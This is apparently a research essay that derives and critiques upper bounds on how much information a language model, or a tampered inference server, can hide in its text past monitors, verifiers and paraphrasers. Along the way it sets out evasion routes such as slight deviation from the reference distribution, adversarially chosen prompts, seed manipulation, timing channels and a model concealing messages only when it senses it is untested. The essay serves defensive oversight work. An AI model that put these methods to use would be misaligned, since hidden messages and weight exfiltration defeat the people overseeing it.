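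A secret key K doesn't raise the limit. The decoder knows the key, so the relevant quantity is I(M; X | Q, K), which is at most H(X | Q, K). Knowing the key can't increase the average uncertainty about the text, so this is at most H(X | Q). The bound holds even if the encoder and decoder have unlimited computing power and, by the data-processing inequality, it still holds after the text is paraphrased.

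However, H(X | Q) depends on the encoder. An unconstrained encoder can make its texts arbitrarily unpredictable, so a ceiling on capacity requires a constraint on the encoder's texts.

### Innocent text as a reference

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, supplied the standard constraint. He treats the monitor's task as a statistical test between two distributions: P, the distribution of innocent texts, and S, the distribution of the encoder's texts. He measures security by the relative entropy between them, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

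D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / S(x)).

D is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The scheme is then perfectly secure, because a text gives the monitor no evidence about whether it hides a message. The encoder's texts also have the same entropy as innocent texts, so that entropy is a ceiling on the capacity of any perfectly secure encoder.

When D is above zero, it limits how well any monitor can do. For example, a monitor that never flags an innocent text must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the texts that carry a payload. This minimum is about 93% when D is 0.1 bits and about 0.1% when D is 10 bits.

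The definition needs a distribution of innocent texts. If a program steers the word choices of a known model, that distribution can be the model's ordinary output. But if the model itself is suspected of hiding messages, there may be no innocent distribution to compare its output with.

### Undetectable encoders exist

The ceiling for undetectable encoders matters because Hopper, von Ahn and Langford (2009) proved, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, that such encoders can be built under weak conditions. They relax Cachin's requirement slightly by allowing the two distributions to differ, as long as no monitor with a feasible amount of computation can tell them apart, even one that knows the scheme and chooses the payloads.

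Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The encoder must also be able to sample innocent text that fits the conversation so far, and that text must vary enough. Hopper and colleagues argued that one-way functions and sampling are necessary as well as sufficient. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2016) disputed the need for one-way functions by presenting a protocol with nearly optimal bandwidth that they describe as unconditionally secure. Some assumption about the innocent texts still seems unavoidable. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) builds perfectly secure schemes for sources with a finite memory and shows that steganography runs into basic computational limits without assumptions about the source.

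Hopper and colleagues' scheme draws innocent texts until one matches the payload under a secret key, so a 20-bit block takes about a million draws. They prove that any scheme needs nearly as many draws if it must work on every kind of innocent text and can learn about that text only by sampling.

They also prove a limit based on the most likely text. Suppose this text makes up an eighth of innocent texts, and an encoder always sends 4 bits, so there are 16 possible payloads. With any given key, the text can stand for only one payload. It then appears at most one time in 16, half as often as it should, and a monitor with enough texts will notice. A payload of fixed size can therefore have at most −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. This limit is the min-entropy, which is never higher than the entropy. A scheme that sends more bits with unlikely texts than with likely ones can still average close to the entropy.

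The security proofs require a perfect source of samples, one that lets the encoder make independent draws and return to an earlier point in the conversation. Hopper and colleagues warn that a human writer may not be such a source. A language model comes much closer, because a program can rerun it from any point. So a monitor that only reads the text can't push the ceiling much below the model's entropy, however good its statistical tests are. To lower the ceiling further, the monitor has to change the text or use more information, for instance by recomputing the output from a recorded random seed.

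### How close practice comes

Recent schemes use nearly all of this entropy. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) compared their scheme with six earlier ones. Each scheme hid random 128-bit payloads in 1,000 texts generated by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Among the schemes that leave the model's probabilities unchanged, iMEC used 71% of the entropy, the better version of Discop 95% and SparSamp 97%. Yan and Murawaki's scheme used 99.98%, or 5.93 bits per token. They found similar results with two other older models, the larger of which was Llama-2-7b. They have no rigorous proof that utilisation is always this high.

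In two of their nine tests with different payload lengths, the scheme seemed to use slightly more than 100% of the entropy, at most 100.43%. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the percentage divides an average payload per token by an average entropy per token, and the two averages need not match exactly in a finite sample. Their encoder also stops writing once the payload is complete, and the next-token entropies don't account for where the text stops.

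Older schemes waste entropy mainly because the decoder must extract whole bits from each token separately. If several possible payloads lead to the same token, the encoder must send fewer bits at that point or none. Newer schemes carry the ambiguity forward to later tokens. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* does this by keeping a list of payloads that are still possible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes a provably secure scheme with competitive capacity that only requests ordinary samples from the model, so the encoder doesn't need to see the model's probabilities. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language-model steganography can hide almost as many bits as the entropy of the response, provided nobody changes the text.

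Some of a model's entropy is lost when its tokens are converted to text. The word "mistrust" can be a single token or two tokens, "mis" and "trust", and both look the same to a reader. The visible text therefore has less entropy than the token sequence, which lowers the ceiling for a decoder that sees only the text. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* reports rates close to this lower ceiling with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, more than 160% above its predecessor's in some English tests.

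When an encoder must match a known model's distribution exactly and its text arrives unaltered, its capacity is close to the entropy of the visible text, and the demonstrated rate nearly reaches that ceiling. *Shifting-Merging* (2025) notes a trend of decreasing entropy in language models. As their next words become more predictable, the ceiling for this kind of encoder tends to fall.

### Why next-token entropies can mislead

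Testers usually calculate a text's entropy by adding up the entropies of the next-token distributions, H(p₁) + H(p₂) + …, and averaging the sum over many texts. *Relatively-Secure LLM-Based Steganography via Constrained Markov Decision Processes for High-Efficiency Embedding* (Huang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives this average as the expected payload of a perfectly secure scheme. The calculation is correct if the distributions depend only on the public context and the earlier tokens, because the entropy of a sequence is the sum of the average uncertainties at each step.

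The shortcut fails if the payload is in the model's private context. For example, a developer could put a message in hidden instructions and tell the model to encode it. The next-token distributions then depend on the payload, so the sum gives H(X | Q, M) instead of H(X | Q). The basic formula subtracts H(X | Q, M), the part of the text's entropy that carries no payload.

The error is greatest at temperature zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one. Every next-token distribution then has zero entropy, so the sum is zero. But the model can still transmit, because a different payload in its private context produces a different text.

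Roger and Greenblatt ran most of their prompted encoders at temperature zero. One of them began its answer with one of 16 introductions, depending on the payload. Its sampling entropy was zero, because someone who had the hidden instructions could predict each answer. The answer could still carry the full 4 bits if the model followed its instructions, because someone who had only the question faced at least 16 equally likely answers. The relevant entropy therefore includes the variation between payloads as well as the randomness of sampling.

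A model that reasons privately before it answers poses the same problem. Once the reasoning has settled what to write, the next-token entropies of the answer may be tiny. If they are summed with the private reasoning as context, the total leaves out all the variation in the answer that comes from the reasoning, and that variation could carry a payload.

### An upper bound from surprisal

To calculate H(X | Q) directly, a tester would need the probability of each text averaged over all payloads, and for an unknown encoder nobody has that. There is a usable substitute. Take any reference model R that sees only the public context and assigns probabilities to texts. The surprisal of a text x after a question q is −log₂ R(x | q), so a text to which R gives a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. For the encoder's texts, the average surprisal is

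E[−log₂ R(X | Q)] = H(X | Q) + D̄,

where D̄ is the average relative entropy between the encoder's distribution and the reference model's. Relative entropy is never negative, so

I(M; X | Q) ≤ H(X | Q) ≤ E[−log₂ R(X | Q)].

The average surprisal is therefore an upper bound on the payload. The tester can compute it from the questions, the texts and a reference model, without the payloads or the code.

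In the example with 16 introductions, suppose that everything after the introduction is fixed and R gives it a probability of 1. If R gives each introduction a probability of 1/16, the average surprisal is exactly 4 bits. If R gives one introduction a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/30, the average surprisal is 1/16 × 1 + 15/16 × 4.91, or about 4.7 bits. The worse reference model gives a higher bound, but the bound is still valid.

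Any reference model gives a valid bound, but one that predicts the encoder's texts well gives a tighter one. A tester could train the model on a separate batch of those texts. It must not be trained on the texts used for the measurement, because it could memorise them and make the average surprisal far too low. It must also have no access to hidden instructions or private reasoning, or the problem with next-token entropies returns. The bound still holds when different token sequences produce the same visible text, because the surprisal of any one sequence is at least as high as that of the text, whose probability includes every sequence that would produce it.

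The surprisal bound holds even when the entropy of innocent text doesn't limit the payload. Computers make random choices with a formula that starts from a seed. With a 64-bit seed, a model can give at most 2⁶⁴ different answers to a question, so its output has at most 64 bits of entropy. An encoder could hide far more than 64 bits in texts that no feasible test can tell from the model's usual ones. But a monitor can feasibly measure surprisal, and could detect the encoder's texts if they were noticeably more surprising on average. The encoder's payload therefore can't noticeably exceed the average surprisal of ordinary answers.

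Rinberg and colleagues describe a filter that flags texts with high perplexity, a measure based on the average surprisal per token. They point out that an adversary can hide information without raising the perplexity. The surprisal bound limits how much the adversary can hide this way, but the limit is high because ordinary text is fairly surprising.

### What the bound assumes

The bound applies to the true average surprisal, which a tester can only estimate from a sample. The sample must be representative of the texts the encoder will write in use, including the payloads it will send. A model that hides messages only when it detects no sign of testing could have a low average surprisal in the test and a much higher one afterwards.

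Rare texts can distort the average even without deception by the model. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a long string of random characters that holds 50,000 bits. This adds 5 bits to the average answer, but a test with 300 answers has a 97% chance of missing it. A confidence interval based on the other answers would not reveal the problem, because surprisal has no fixed maximum.

X must also include everything the decoder can observe. Hopper and colleagues mention that a sender could communicate through actions or timing, such as an extra half-second pause between two words. If a decoder can distinguish 1,024 delays before an answer, the delay alone can carry 10 bits, and a reference model that scores only the words would leave them out. Whether to answer and how many messages to send can also carry information. A tester can include these choices in X if the reference model assigns probabilities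 to them, but otherwise the bound covers only the text.

Each message becomes part of the public context for the next, so the total payload over several messages is at most the sum of their average surprisals. A low limit per message therefore doesn't prevent a large transfer over millions of messages.

### 783 bits and 2 bits

Roger and Greenblatt's figures show roughly how far a ceiling of this kind can be from a demonstrated rate. Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to the AlpacaEval questions averaged about 783 bits of sampling entropy over 1,274 characters, or 0.61 bits per character. The researchers calculated this by adding up the next-token entropies for one answer to each question. This shortcut works here because the model was answering ordinarily, with no payload in its context. Almost all of the schemes in their experiment got less than 2 bits per answer through the paraphraser. The entropy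 is about 390 times that 2-bit figure on the AlpacaEval questions, and about 260 times on the mathematics questions, where the entropy was 521 bits.

These factors don't measure the elicitation gap, because the 783-bit ceiling is calculated from the text before paraphrasing. By the data-processing inequality, no more than 783 bits can survive paraphrasing, but the paraphraser may destroy nearly all of the hidden information whichever encoder is used. The true ceiling after paraphrasing could be a few bits or several hundred, and we can't determine it from the entropy of the original text.

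The comparison also mixes different models. Only the two watermarking schemes used Llama2-7B-Chat, and Roger and Greenblatt do not report next-token entropies for the models used for the other four schemes.

The 783-bit ceiling applies only to encoders whose texts are, on average, no more surprising to Llama2-7B-Chat than its own answers. The experiment allowed other encoders too, because Roger and Greenblatt required good answers, not unsurprising ones. An encoder that put made-up acronyms into a good answer could exceed the model's usual surprisal. Bounding its payload would require measuring the surprisal of its own texts.

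Without the paraphraser, most of the factor disappears, since a scheme that used 99% of the entropy would send about 775 bits in an average AlpacaEval answer. So the two figures are far apart mainly because the paraphraser removes information, the tested schemes handle paraphrasing poorly, or both. Some loss is normal for any code that has to survive editing. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that even the highest-rate robust watermarks embed about 1 bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. At that rate, an answer with 783 bits of entropy would hold about 6 bits. Known designs achieve this rate under their own assumptions about editing, so it isn't an upper bound either.

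### Encoders that depart slightly from the reference

An encoder can send more than the entropy of innocent text if it accepts some risk of detection. Suppose an ordinary model chooses between two words and uses the rarer one 1% of the time. The entropy of that choice is 0.081 bits. An encoder that uses the rarer word 5% of the time can send 0.286 bits, three and a half times as much.

Huang and colleagues study how an encoder can best use a limited amount of deviation, measured by total variation distance. In their simplest model, with two tokens, the encoder should deviate where the next token is almost certain, because a small change there adds the most entropy. In larger models, it must also consider how each change affects the entropy of later tokens. The largest models they examine have three tokens or a memory of two, so their results show a tendency but can't be applied directly to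 real language models.

Detection becomes easier as texts accumulate. In 1,000 choices between the two words, ordinary text would use the rarer one about 10 times, give or take 3, while the encoder's text would use it about 50 times. Much smaller distortions also add up. In Yan and Murawaki's comparison, arithmetic coding used 99.8% of GPT-2's entropy but had an average relative entropy of 0.00195 bits per token. At that rate, the total would reach 1 bit after about 500 tokens, and a monitor that never flags innocent text would miss at least half of such passages. After about 5,000 tokens, the total would be 10 bits, and that minimum would fall to one in a thousand.

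The same applies to the encoder from the ICML 2026 paper. A classifier could separate its texts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.62. Averaging the scores of 25 texts would raise the AUC to about 0.94 if the texts are independent and the classifier's scores are roughly normally distributed.

To keep the overall risk of detection constant, an encoder has to deviate less per choice as the number of choices grows. In the two-word example, the number of rare words in n innocent choices has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99 × n), or about 0.1√n. An encoder that stays within one standard deviation can add about 0.1√n rare words. Each adds about log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, so the extra payload is about 0.66√n bits.

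This is a case of the square-root law, under which the payload an encoder can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows with the square root of the amount of cover material. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a cover four times as large, which can hide only twice as many bits, so the rate per element halves. It presents the law as valid for any steganographic technique.

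*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that proofs of the square root law rest on fairly restrictive assumptions about the encoder. In some other models the payload grows in direct proportion to the length of the cover, and the paper attributes the disagreement mainly to different views of which encoders are realistic. The law suits an encoder that alters an existing photograph without knowing the exact statistics of photographs, because every change leaves a small trace. An encoder could avoid these traces if it could match the innocent distribution exactly.

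When the encoder knows the language model's probabilities, the square-root law therefore limits only the part of the payload above the model's entropy. In the two-word example, 1,000 choices give 81 bits without deviating from those probabilities, and deviating adds about 21 more at a risk of one standard deviation. With 100,000 choices, the undetectable part is about 8,080 bits and deviating adds about 209. The undetectable part grows in proportion to the text, and the gain from deviating falls from about a quarter of it to less than 3%.

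## Ceilings from checking or rewriting the text

The entropy ceiling is high because it includes all the random choices behind a text. If the monitor has a record of them, it can work out what the text should have been, which removes most of the encoder's freedom.

### Recomputing the output

Rinberg and colleagues designed a check of this kind to stop the theft of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. In their scenario, an attacker has taken over the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to an accomplice's questions. The server is the encoder, the accomplice is the decoder and the weights are the payload.

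The server picks each token by adding a random number to the model's score for every possible token and taking the highest total. A seed determines the random numbers. A trusted computer logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate verifier with its own copy of the model computes the token the server should have picked at each position. The verifier gets the scores for all positions by running the logged answer through the model once, rather than generating a new answer, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the comparison at the next.

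Even an honest server sometimes picks a different token. Computers round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the server handles at once. When the two highest totals are nearly equal, a rounding error can swap them. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that in tests with Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, changing the number of simultaneous requests altered 0.36% to 0.59% of the tokens. The verifier therefore has to accept every token that numerical noise could plausibly explain. Rinberg and colleagues estimate the probability that noise of a given size would have given a token the highest total, and accept the token if this probability is above a threshold.

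The ceiling follows from counting. If Aₜ tokens are acceptable at position t, the server's choice there can carry at most log₂ Aₜ bits: nothing if only one token is acceptable, 1 bit if there are two, 2 bits if there are four. For the whole answer, the limit is

log₂ A₁ + log₂ A₂ + log₂ A₃ + …

As in the example of ten places with four wordings, this limit comes from counting the possible answers, so it holds for every encoder, provided the number of acceptable tokens at each position is the same along every acceptable answer. A mistake in the noise estimate changes how often the verifier rejects honest tokens, but it doesn't invalidate the count, which uses the tokens the verifier actually accepts.

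### The measured ceiling

Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and generated up to 500 tokens for each. With a false-positive rate below 0.01%, they report that less than 0.5% of the information remains usable for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so a leak that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days.

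The 0.5% is relative to the paper's baseline of about 16 bits per token, which assumes a free choice from the whole vocabulary, so it comes to about 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in a 500-token answer. An encoder that kept to the model's usual distribution might have started with only 2 bits per token, so a drop to 0.08 would slow it by a factor of 25.

A limit on the rate also protects large payloads much better than small ones. At 0.08 bits per token, sending 30 billion 16-bit weights (480 billion bits) would take 6 trillion tokens, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take 3,200 tokens, or about seven long answers.

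The paper uses "false-positive rate" in two ways. Its formal definition of a secure check counts the honest answers that the check flags, but the 0.01% in the experiment is the share of honest tokens flagged. If tokens were flagged independently at that rate, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one flagged token. The evidence that a check can have both a low ceiling and few false positives comes from the experiment, not from the paper's general theorem. The theorem bounds both the leak and the false positives, but its bound on false positives falls below 100% only at thresholds so lenient that the whole vocabulary could pass.

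The experiment's likelihood estimate wrongly gave about 0.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest tokens the worst possible score. To avoid flagging all of these, Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. A token that fails the likelihood test is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices before the random numbers are added (the top eight in the main result), and "dangerous" otherwise. Only dangerous tokens count as false positives.

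If suspicious tokens could pass without limit, at least eight tokens would be acceptable at every position, and the ceiling would be at least 3 bits per token instead of 0.08. The 0.08 figure therefore holds only if an additional rule keeps suspicious tokens close to their share of honest text, which was below 0.5% in the main result. The paper leaves that rule to whoever runs the system.

Even with such a rule, the calculation omits the information carried by the positions of the suspicious tokens. It counts 3 bits for each suspicious token, which covers only the choice among eight tokens. If 0.5% of positions may hold a suspicious token, the choice of positions can carry up to h(0.005), or about 0.045 bits per token, where h is the binary entropy. Adding this raises the ceiling from 0.08 to about 0.125 bits per token. That is 0.8% of the baseline, so the slowdown is closer to 130 than to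 200.

### Turning the count into an alarm

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest possible rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. For each of four models, they resampled recorded answers into 1,000 streams of 250 answers. The rule raised an alarm in 98% to 100% of the honest streams. It missed a simulated encoder that didn't know the seed, because that encoder's tokens were suspicious but not dangerous.

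Even a very low rate per token can produce this many false alarms. The 250 honest answers contained about 52,000 to 112,000 tokens, depending on the model, so a rate of 0.01% would produce about 5 to 11 dangerous tokens.

Their own rule collects evidence over many answers. A score starts at 1 and rises whenever an answer contains mismatches that numerical noise rarely causes in honest traffic. Otherwise it falls or stays the same. The rule raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as the prompts, model and hardware stay similar to those used for calibration. The rule detected the same encoder in every stream, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

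An encoder that knows the seed is harder to detect, and some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected through all 250 answers. Detection depended on how often an honest server's tokens differed from the recomputed ones. They differed 0.40% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.55% for Qwen3-32B, but 1.65% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1.75% for OLMoE-1B-7B. At the highest leak rates tested, the monitor detected the encoder in every stream on the first two models and almost never on the other two. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that verification can limit this channel but can't remove it, because a server has to send output to its users.

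For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest undetected rate demonstrated was 0.030 bits per token, assuming the receiver can see the model's token probabilities, which several commercial services don't provide. With the corrected ceiling of 0.125, capacity would lie between 0.030 and 0.125 bits per token, a range of about a factor of four. Few other estimates of steganographic capacity are that tight, but this one depends on the ceiling's assumption about which texts the encoder will write.

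### Prompts and texts outside the sample

The counting argument is a proof, but it depends on a measured number. Rinberg and colleagues counted acceptable tokens along honest answers to ordinary prompts. In their scenario, the accomplice writes the questions and could look for prompts that leave more tokens acceptable. The paper names this as an open problem. Longer prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the check only slightly, but nobody had chosen those prompts to defeat it.

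The encoder's choices can also change the count, because each token affects which tokens are acceptable later. Suppose two tokens are acceptable at the first position. The first leaves only one acceptable token at the second position, and the other leaves eight. That makes nine acceptable answers, which can carry log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If the honest answer follows the first branch, a count along it gives only 1 bit.

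The ceiling also depends on the hardware. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the resulting tree of answers had two possible continuations. With Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, only 0.2% had more than one. These figures understate the number of acceptable tokens. If noise swaps two tokens only once in a hundred runs, the second may seldom appear in honest text, but the verifier may still have to accept it, and then the position counts as a full bit.

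An operator could avoid depending on ordinary prompts by enforcing the ceiling instead of estimating it. The verifier already has Aₜ for every position of a logged answer, so it could add up log₂ Aₜ and release only answers whose total is at most B bits. If each token were picked uniformly at random from the acceptable ones, the probability of producing a particular answer would be 1/(A₁ × A₂ × …), which is at least 2^(−B) for any answer within the budget. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^B answers to a given question and seed can be released. This limit holds for every prompt and every encoder, though a blocked answer adds one more possible outcome. The drawbacks are that the verifier has to check every answer before release, when a random sample would otherwise be enough, and that honest answers over the budget are blocked.

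### Two theorems for a receiver without the seed

Rinberg and colleagues also derive limits for an accomplice who doesn't know the seed. They use a simplified model in which each position independently has q acceptable tokens with probability p and only one otherwise. From their experiments they take p = 0.02 and q = 2. The choice among acceptable tokens can then carry an average of p log₂ q, or 0.02, bits per token. Their Theorem 5.3 adds a small margin to this figure, because a server with limited time can still search for answers in which more positions than usual have multiple acceptable tokens.

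Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that the server must commit to each token before it receives the random numbers for the next one. The paper presents the result as the stronger of the two, but the printed formula gives a much weaker limit:

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1) = 1 − 0.14 − 0 ≈ 0.86 bits per token.

This formula describes a channel that delivers the wrong symbol 98% of the time. With two symbols, such a channel is very informative, because the receiver can flip every symbol. The proof describes a different channel, in which the symbol is random 98% of the time, so it is correct in half of those cases. The error rate is then 49%, and the formula gives 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token.

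The corrected value would be far stronger than Theorem 5.3, but it assumes that every token outside the encoder's control looks like a fair coin flip to the receiver. Real text is more predictable, and a deviation from a predictable token carries more information because it is easier to notice. The 0.02 bits from counting is the safer figure within this simplified model.

### A tampered server or a model that hides messages itself

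The verifier compares the server's output with that of a trusted copy of the model. If the model itself hides messages, because of its training or instructions in its private context, the trusted copy produces the same hidden messages. Every token matches, so the verifier detects nothing, however large the payload. The ceiling from recomputation therefore limits only what a tampered server can add to the model's output. Limiting the reasoning encoded in correctly computed output still requires the ceiling from entropy.

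Against a tampered server, the ceiling also depends on conditions outside the text. The server must not be able to influence the seed, because otherwise it could choose among several correctly computed answers that would all pass. A choice among 1,024 seeds could add up to 10 bits. The log must be complete, and the accomplice must learn nothing from timing. If the verifier checks only a sample, the server must not be able to predict which answers are in it. If 1% of answers are altered, an unpredictable sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one altered answer.

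### Rewriting as a noisy channel

A developer who suspects a model of hiding information in its text can rewrite that text. In the 2023 experiment, six schemes got little information past a paraphraser, and information theory offers a way to set an upper bound on what any scheme could get past this kind of defence.

Let W(y | x) be the probability that the paraphraser turns text x into text y. Choose any reference distribution R over paraphrases that doesn't depend on the payload, such as the texts a trusted model would write if it saw only the user's question. The relative entropy

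D(x) = Σ W(y | x) log₂ (W(y | x) / R(y)),

summed over all possible paraphrases y, measures how far the paraphraser's output for x departs from the reference. For every encoder and decoder,

I(M; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) ≤ average of D(x) ≤ largest D(x),

where M is the payload, X the encoder's text and Y the paraphrase, all for a given question. The first step is the data-processing inequality. The second holds because the average of D(x) equals I(X; Y) plus the relative entropy between the true distribution of paraphrases and R, which can't be negative. The third holds because no average exceeds its largest term.

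*Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026) gives this argument for any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs. As with the surprisal bound, a bad choice of R makes the ceiling too high but never invalid. The best choice of R brings the largest divergence, and so the ceiling, down to exactly the capacity, by a classical result of Gallager and Ryabko cited in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012).

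D(x) also equals the average surprisal of the paraphrases under R minus the entropy of the paraphraser's random choices. The first term alone would be the kind of surprisal bound that applies to unparaphrased text. Subtracting the entropy accounts for the paraphraser's randomness, which lowers the ceiling.

In the earlier answer with ten places, suppose the paraphraser reduces the four wordings in each place to two. It usually picks the one that matches the original, but switches to the other with probability e. Let R assign the two equal probability. Every input then has the same divergence, and the ceiling for the whole answer is 10 × (1 − h(e)) bits.

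| Chance that the paraphraser keeps the matching wording | Ceiling for the answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 bits |
| 90% | 5.3 bits |
| 75% | 1.9 bits |
| 60% | 0.29 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits |

In this example the ceilings equal the capacities. If R instead chose one wording 70% of the time in each place, the ceiling in the second row would rise to 11.5 bits, which is still valid but looser than the ceiling from counting the possible outputs.

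Nobody can list W in full for a real paraphraser, because there are too many texts. But if the paraphraser is a language model whose probabilities are available, a tester can estimate D(x) for any text x. The tester samples paraphrases of x, computes the probability of each under the paraphraser and under the reference model, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. The tester doesn't need a payload or a decoder.

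### The search for the worst text

A ceiling for all encoders requires the largest D(x) over every text that an encoder may write. The tester then searches for the worst input instead of the best encoder and decoder, which is simpler because the tester can score each text separately. If a tester tries 10,000 texts and the largest divergence is 6 bits, the true maximum is at least about 6 bits and may be far higher. This result is only a lower bound on the ceiling. To establish the ceiling itself, the tester needs a further argument that limits D(x) for the untested texts.

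For weaker claims, an average of D(x) is enough, and the maximum isn't needed. For one particular encoder, the average over its own texts is an upper bound on what any decoder could recover from the paraphrases. Testers could use this bound to close the decoder's half of the elicitation gap, since it would show whether a failed decoder had missed anything substantial. For a perfectly undetectable encoder, whose texts have the same distribution as ordinary ones, the average over ordinary texts gives the same bound. Both averages are estimated from samples, which can miss rare texts with a very large divergence and so make the estimates too low.

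The maximum can't be close to zero for a useful paraphraser. *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023) notes that mutual information must be small if the output hardly changes with the input. A paraphraser could achieve this by ignoring the text and answering the question afresh, but that would waste the original model's work. A useful paraphraser preserves meaning, which can also carry a payload. Anwar and colleagues point out that a paraphraser that loses nothing must by definition preserve such a payload. If a question has 32 acceptable answers that differ in meaning and the paraphraser keeps them distinct, the capacity is at least 5 bits, however much the wording changes.

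This limitation also appears in experiments. In May 2026, *Conceptual Steganography* found that information hidden with its method survived standard paraphrasing better than information hidden with a word-level scheme. A better-informed paraphraser removed much of the information hidden with the paper's method, but not all of it.

A developer could also build the limit into the paraphraser. At each token, the system would mix the paraphraser's probabilities with those of a reference model that is given only the question and the paraphrase so far. It would adjust the mix until its relative entropy from the reference model was at most b bits. Relative entropies add up along a text, so the total for a paraphrase of n tokens would be at most n × b bits for any input, including untested ones. With 300 tokens and b = 0.01, the ceiling would be 3 bits per answer.

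The same 3 bits would have to cover everything useful in the answer that the reference model couldn't have written from the question alone. If the suspect model has solved a problem for which the reference model gives 1,000 solutions equal probability, reporting the right one reliably takes about 10 bits, so the paraphraser would usually lose it. A better reference model reduces the number of bits needed because it can produce more of the answer from the question alone, and a developer could also allow more bits for difficult questions. But the calculation treats a correct solution and a hidden message of the same length identically, so any bits allowed for one are also available to the other.

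## Safety margins on a measured rate

A developer without a useful ceiling can multiply the demonstrated rate r by a safety margin k and treat the product as a working limit on capacity:

L = k × r.

If the best tested scheme sends 2 bits per answer and the safety factor k is 10, the working limit is 20 bits per answer. This limit holds only if capacity is at most ten times the demonstrated rate. Nobody has tested this assumption about encoders and decoders, and no theorem supports it.

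A tester should apply the margin to the upper end of the confidence interval, so that the margin doesn't also have to cover sampling error. For a decoder that recovers 128 of 256 six-bit payloads, the upper end is 2.4 bits and the measured rate is 2.0. Multiplication works badly for very low rates, because ten times zero is still zero, and using the confidence limit only partly fixes this. In the earlier example of a decoder that recovered none of 256 thirty-bit payloads, a tenfold margin raises the limit from 0.26 to 2.6 bits, but partly correct guesses could carry 25 bits.

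### Choosing the factor

One way to choose k is to look at how much training has improved on prompting in the past. This assumes that the next improvement will be no larger than the last one. To help size such a margin, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering research questions. With the raw version of GPT-4, the agent succeeded 5% of the time. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30%, about the same gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

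None of these tasks involved hidden messages, but the results show how much k depends on the starting point. If 5%, 30% and 38% were recovery rates for a 6-bit payload, the exact-recovery formula would convert them to 0.035, 0.93 and 1.34 bits. The rise from 5% to 30% would suggest a margin of about 27, and the rise from 30% to 38% a margin of 1.4. The first margin may be too large because METR had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model. The second may be too small because METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface and left many obvious techniques untried.

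The ratio of trained to prompted rates is even less stable for steganography. In the 2025 study by Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, the best trained model sent roughly a tenth as much as the best prompted model, which would make k less than 1. In Schulz and colleagues' packing problem, training raised a model's accuracy from chance to perfect, so no finite factor describes the gain.

The improvement from one model generation to the next is another candidate for k. Using it assumes that testers tried equally good schemes on both generations and that both models cooperated. In Karpov's counting task, GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5 models because the newer models refused more often, so the ratio there reflects willingness as much as ability. In a post on forecasting gains from enhancements made after training, Eli and Joel measure each gain by the extra training compute that would produce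 the same performance, and they acknowledge a lot of guesswork. Even an exact figure would have to be converted into a ratio of hidden bits to serve as k, because a technique equivalent to five times the training compute wouldn't necessarily multiply the hidden bits by five.

A tester could also compare novices with experts. When Tailor and colleagues explained where to find the hidden symbols, Claude-Haiku-4.5 recovered 57 payloads instead of 5, a factor of 11, and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 30 instead of 16, a factor of 1.9. This ratio depends on how poor the novice's attempt is. METR found that two publicly available agent programs did noticeably worse than its own simplest agent with the same model. METR's example evaluation protocol (2024) has a more useful criterion, which is whether another team could quickly and predictably improve the result. If so, the testers should keep working on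 it before they apply any margin.

The last candidate for the margin is the ratio of the nearest ceiling to the demonstrated rate. This ratio is about 390 when the ceiling is for ordinary answers before paraphrasing and the rate is the 2-bit result after it. For a tampered server running Qwen3-30B-A3B, it is about 4. It is the largest margin worth using, because it makes the working limit equal to the ceiling. The limit then no longer depends on a guess about untested encoders, but it no longer depends on the measured rate either.

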